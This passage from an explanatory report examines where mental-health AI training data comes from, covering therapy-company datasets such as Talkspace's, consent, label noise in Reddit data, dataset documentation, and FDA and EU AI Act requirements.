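| Clinical interviews | Often a few hundred people or fewer | An examination | One to two hours per person | People who can't or won't attend | Consent; recordings are easy to identify |
| Therapy transcripts | 751 sessions in research, millions of messages in companies | A therapist's routine diagnosis, if the records include one | Access | People not in therapy | Depends on the provider's terms |
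| Synthetic text | No limit | The instruction that produced it | Very little, unless experts write it | Everyone, in a sense | Low risk |

Khoo and colleagues found that researchers who recorded interviews got signed consent, while those who used social media seldom mentioned consent. The sources with the best labels also tend to have the clearest consent, because people have to know about a study before a clinician can examine them for it.

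### Companies that train on therapy sessions

The largest collections of therapy text belong to companies. The best-documented is that of Talkspace, an American service that lets people talk to or text licensed therapists. In January 2025, Talkspace (2025) told investors that its data bank held 140 million messages, 1.2 million diagnoses and 4.3 million therapists' notes. It has since used such data to build Tee, a chatbot that Talkspace (2026) launched in June as a "fine-tuned large language model". According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Tee draws on about 450 million pieces of therapy data, from interactions that users "had consented to share".

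It is unclear what consent means for Talkspace's data. Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*, an April 2026 investigation, reports that users accept a privacy policy allowing the company to use their chat, audio and video to "develop new products". The policy lets EU residents opt out of some processing but offers Americans no equivalent, although they can ask the company to delete their data. In 2022, Talkspace's chief legal officer had told US senators that the company used treatment data strictly for therapeutic purposes. If users consented only by clicking "agree", their consent is much weaker than that of interview-study participants who signed forms.

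The same investigation describes a nurse who sued her former employer for pregnancy discrimination. The employer's lawyers got a court order for her Talkspace records, including every message she had typed to her therapist. A therapist's notes might have been only a few sentences long. The case did not involve training a chatbot, but any company that wants transcripts for training has a reason to keep them in full.

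Talkspace's *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026), updated in November, forbids the outside AI companies that support Tee from training their own models on Tee users' conversations. The restriction does not apply to Talkspace itself. Talkspace's store of therapy text also keeps growing. Its therapists held 933,000 sessions with insured or employer-covered patients in the first half of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

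Less is public about other companies. Slingshot, which makes a chatbot called Ash, advertises pretraining on one of the largest and most diverse behavioural-health datasets ever assembled, without saying where the data came from. Lyra Health says in *Introducing Lyra AI* (2025) that clinicians helped build the product, but does not describe its training data there. Companies that sell note-taking software to therapists differ in how they handle patient data. Jacobin's *Your Therapist’s Notes Could Become Fodder For AI* (2025) found that some companies' terms let them sell therapy records and use those records to train other AI products. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Berries, another note-taking company, says it deletes the audio immediately and does not train on what patients say.

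WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* describes an anonymous company that offered people in therapy $50 for 45 minutes of clear audio of their sessions. At that price, 10,000 sessions would cost $500,000. The psychologist who told WHYY about the offer assumed the company was training a language model, but nobody could identify it.

Talkspace's 1.2 million diagnoses are probably much better labels than subreddit names, since the therapists had at least talked to the patients. But they are routine diagnoses, and two clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials often disagreed on diagnoses of this kind. American insurers also generally pay only for treating a diagnosed condition, which gives therapists a reason to record one. Talkspace told investors that its algorithm predicts suicide risk from conversations with 86% accuracy, but that figure means little without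 the share of patients at risk.

Training on therapy transcripts doesn't guarantee a good chatbot either. Jacobson's *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health* describes how a team at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a therapy chatbot. The team first trained a model on a large collection of posts from peer-support forums, but judged it unsafe because it picked up depressive talk and reinforced users' unhealthy thoughts. The next version trained on psychotherapy transcripts and learned therapists' bad habits, such as generic and stereotyped replies. Clinical experts rated fewer than 15% of its replies as appropriate.

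The team then had psychiatrists and psychologists write dialogues from scratch, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and colleagues reviewed each one. The share of appropriate replies rose above 85%. Jacobson, who led the project, doesn't say how many conversations were rated, so the size of the gap is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The models also predate ChatGPT, and a current model would probably start out much better. The project took more than 100,000 hours of human work, or about 50 years for one full-time person, though not all of that went into writing.

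### Reddit for ideas, patients for tests

It makes sense to reserve Reddit text for uses where wrong labels can't do much harm. Pretraining needs no labels, although MentalBERT's small gains suggest that it doesn't help much. Reddit can also supply hypotheses. If many people on r/bipolar mentioned giving away possessions a few days before an episode, this would be worth investigating even if a researcher didn't know which of them have bipolar disorder. The next step would be to ask patients with a verified diagnosis. If they didn't report the same thing, the idea would be wrong, but nobody would have been harmed.

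A verified test takes a lot of work, but less than people might think. Suppose a health service wants to screen adults, of whom 5% are depressed. Interviewing 2,000 people would find about 100 with depression, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points. The other 1,900 would be enough to measure a specificity of around 99.5% to within about 0.3 points. At one to two hours each, the interviews would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours, a few per cent of the time Therabot took.

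Recruiting people may be harder than interviewing them. If only 10% joined, as in the emergency department, the service would have to approach about 20,000 people. It could interview fewer people by concentrating on those the model flags, but it would also have to interview a random sample of the others to estimate how many ill people the model misses.

### Can a small verified set rescue a large noisy one?

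In principle, yes, if the labelling mistakes don't depend on what the posts say. Turning the earlier formula for random mistakes around gives *p*, the share of some kind of post that really comes from ill people:

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Here *q* is the share of those posts labelled ill, and *a* and *b* are the shares of well and ill people whom the method mislabels. If *a* is 17% and *b* is 6%, as in the earlier example, and 40% of the posts are labelled ill, the true share is about 30%. A researcher can estimate *a* and *b* from a small group of people with verified diagnoses. With 100 verified well people, the estimate of *a* would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points, and with 1,000, to within about 2.

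Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a training method in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*. They train a model on the noisy labels, then average its predictions over the trusted examples in each true category to estimate how often the noisy labels confuse that category with another. They then train a new model that allows for those errors. This method did better than earlier ones on both images and text.

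Much of the noise in those experiments was artificial, though, and didn't depend on the content of each example. A single average error rate doesn't fit r/depression, where forum labels are nearly always wrong for worried spouses and much less often for other posters. Correcting the labels for each kind of post would require people whose diagnostic status has been verified in every group, including any groups that researchers haven't identified.

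In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that methods for learning from cheap, noisy labels depended on clean examples to choose the best version of a model. When the team also trained a model directly on those clean examples, most of the advantage of the complicated methods disappeared, even with only five clean examples per category.

There is less evidence from mental health. Ernala and colleagues' patient model, trained on only 114 people, beat all three proxy models, but the proxy models were also tested on a different platform from the one they were trained on. Pall and Yadav's models improved a lot after training on a few hundred posts from the new platform, but the labels were emotions, not diagnoses. It is hard to find a study that measures how much a classifier trained on Reddit improves after further training on data from people diagnosed by clinicians.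 Until there is one, a team with only a few hundred people with verified diagnoses should probably keep most of them for testing.

### What a dataset should record

The published minimum for documentation is low. According to Di Cara and colleagues, Chancellor and De Choudhury considered five details essential for any paper: the number of data points, the number of features, the algorithm, at least one method of validation, and the performance scores. The list does not include who decided that a person was ill. Only 42% of the 75 papers in Chancellor and De Choudhury's review reported all five details.

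More general standards do cover this. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every dataset come with an explanation of why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and who will maintain it. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) adds the characteristics of the text's writers and annotators. The table adapts these recommendations to mental-health posts.

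| What to record | Error it would expose |
|---|---|
| Platform, forum, archive and dates | Tweets described as Reddit posts; language that has gone out of date |
| Exact search phrases and exclusions | Text that still contains its own label |
| Whether the label covers a post, a person or a period | Posts from healthy years labelled "depression" |
| Who labelled the data, with what training and information | Annotators who confuse "mentioned" with "has" |
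| How the makers chose the controls and checked their health | Ill people in the control group |
| Posts per person and average length, for each group | Classifiers that detect long posts or heavy users |
| Users' age, gender, country and language, and how anyone knows | Models that fail for people missing from the data |
| Share of labels checked against a verified diagnosis | High scores for reproducing wrong labels |
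| Earlier datasets included, with their original labels | Duplicates in the test set; a forum name that has turned into "None" |
| Consent, terms of use and how to handle deletions | Copies of posts that their authors withdrew |

The documentation for most Reddit datasets would have to list zero verified diagnoses. Developers could still use these datasets, but the entry would make clear that the labels are not diagnoses.

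### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, the rules depend on what the maker says the software is for. Software intended to diagnose or treat a mental illness is a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software for a healthy lifestyle that has nothing to do with any disease is not a medical device. The FDA could regulate some low-risk products that fall between these two groups, but chooses not to. A company could therefore need the FDA's permission to sell a Reddit-trained model as a depression test, but perhaps not to sell the same model as a mood diary.

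The FDA's advisers met on November 6, 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but no generative AI device for mental health. An FDA official said that the agency's assessment of a diagnostic tool depends partly on the tool's role, its data sources and how its developers built the algorithm. The agency does not ban Reddit data, but a company that used them would have to show that its product works despite them.

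The committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA and mostly concerned a hypothetical chatbot for major depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), trial participants should resemble real patients, and the analysis should consider false negatives, meaning ill people whom the product misses. The label should say where the product's trial data came from, and several members also wanted it to name the underlying language model. The committee was more comfortable with such software for mild symptoms than for moderate to severe depression. For versions people could use without a clinician, it suggested a built-in way to confirm that the user has a diagnosed depressive disorder.

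Kintsugi, a company that screens for depression from people's voices, told the committee that it validates its tool in blinded trials against diagnoses from structured clinical interviews.

Jacobson urged the FDA to approve products with expert-reviewed training data, human oversight and continued monitoring. Jacobson, who makes such a product, would benefit from that standard, but the argument that current rules burden the wrong companies has some merit. The Society for Digital Mental Health notes in its slides that general chatbots, which many people use for support, need no clinical validation because nobody markets them as clinical tools. Slingshot, by contrast, withdrew Ash from Britain in January 2026 amid uncertainty about how regulators would classify it.

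The wellness category was the main point of dispute. A psychologist from Slingshot told the committee that existing guidance is enough for low-risk products. Diana Zuckerman, head of a health research nonprofit, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The line can also blur within a single product, as it does with Tee. Talkspace's privacy policy calls Tee a well-being guide that doesn't diagnose or treat anyone, but its launch announcement promises that Tee can identify ten kinds of risk, including suicide and violence. *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, notes that the FDA does not regulate most current AI mental-health tools.

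### What the EU's AI Act will ask for

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data for systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". Developers must examine where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned them, and which groups are missing. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which is a question of construct validity. A company that labelled everyone in r/depression as depressed would have to write that assumption down and defend it to whoever checks the system.

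In July 2026, lawmakers postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as triage of emergency patients, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. EU medical device law already requires clinical evidence for diagnostic software, so a company can't sell an untested depression detector to hospitals in the meantime. As in the United States, much depends on whether the company calls its product a medical device.
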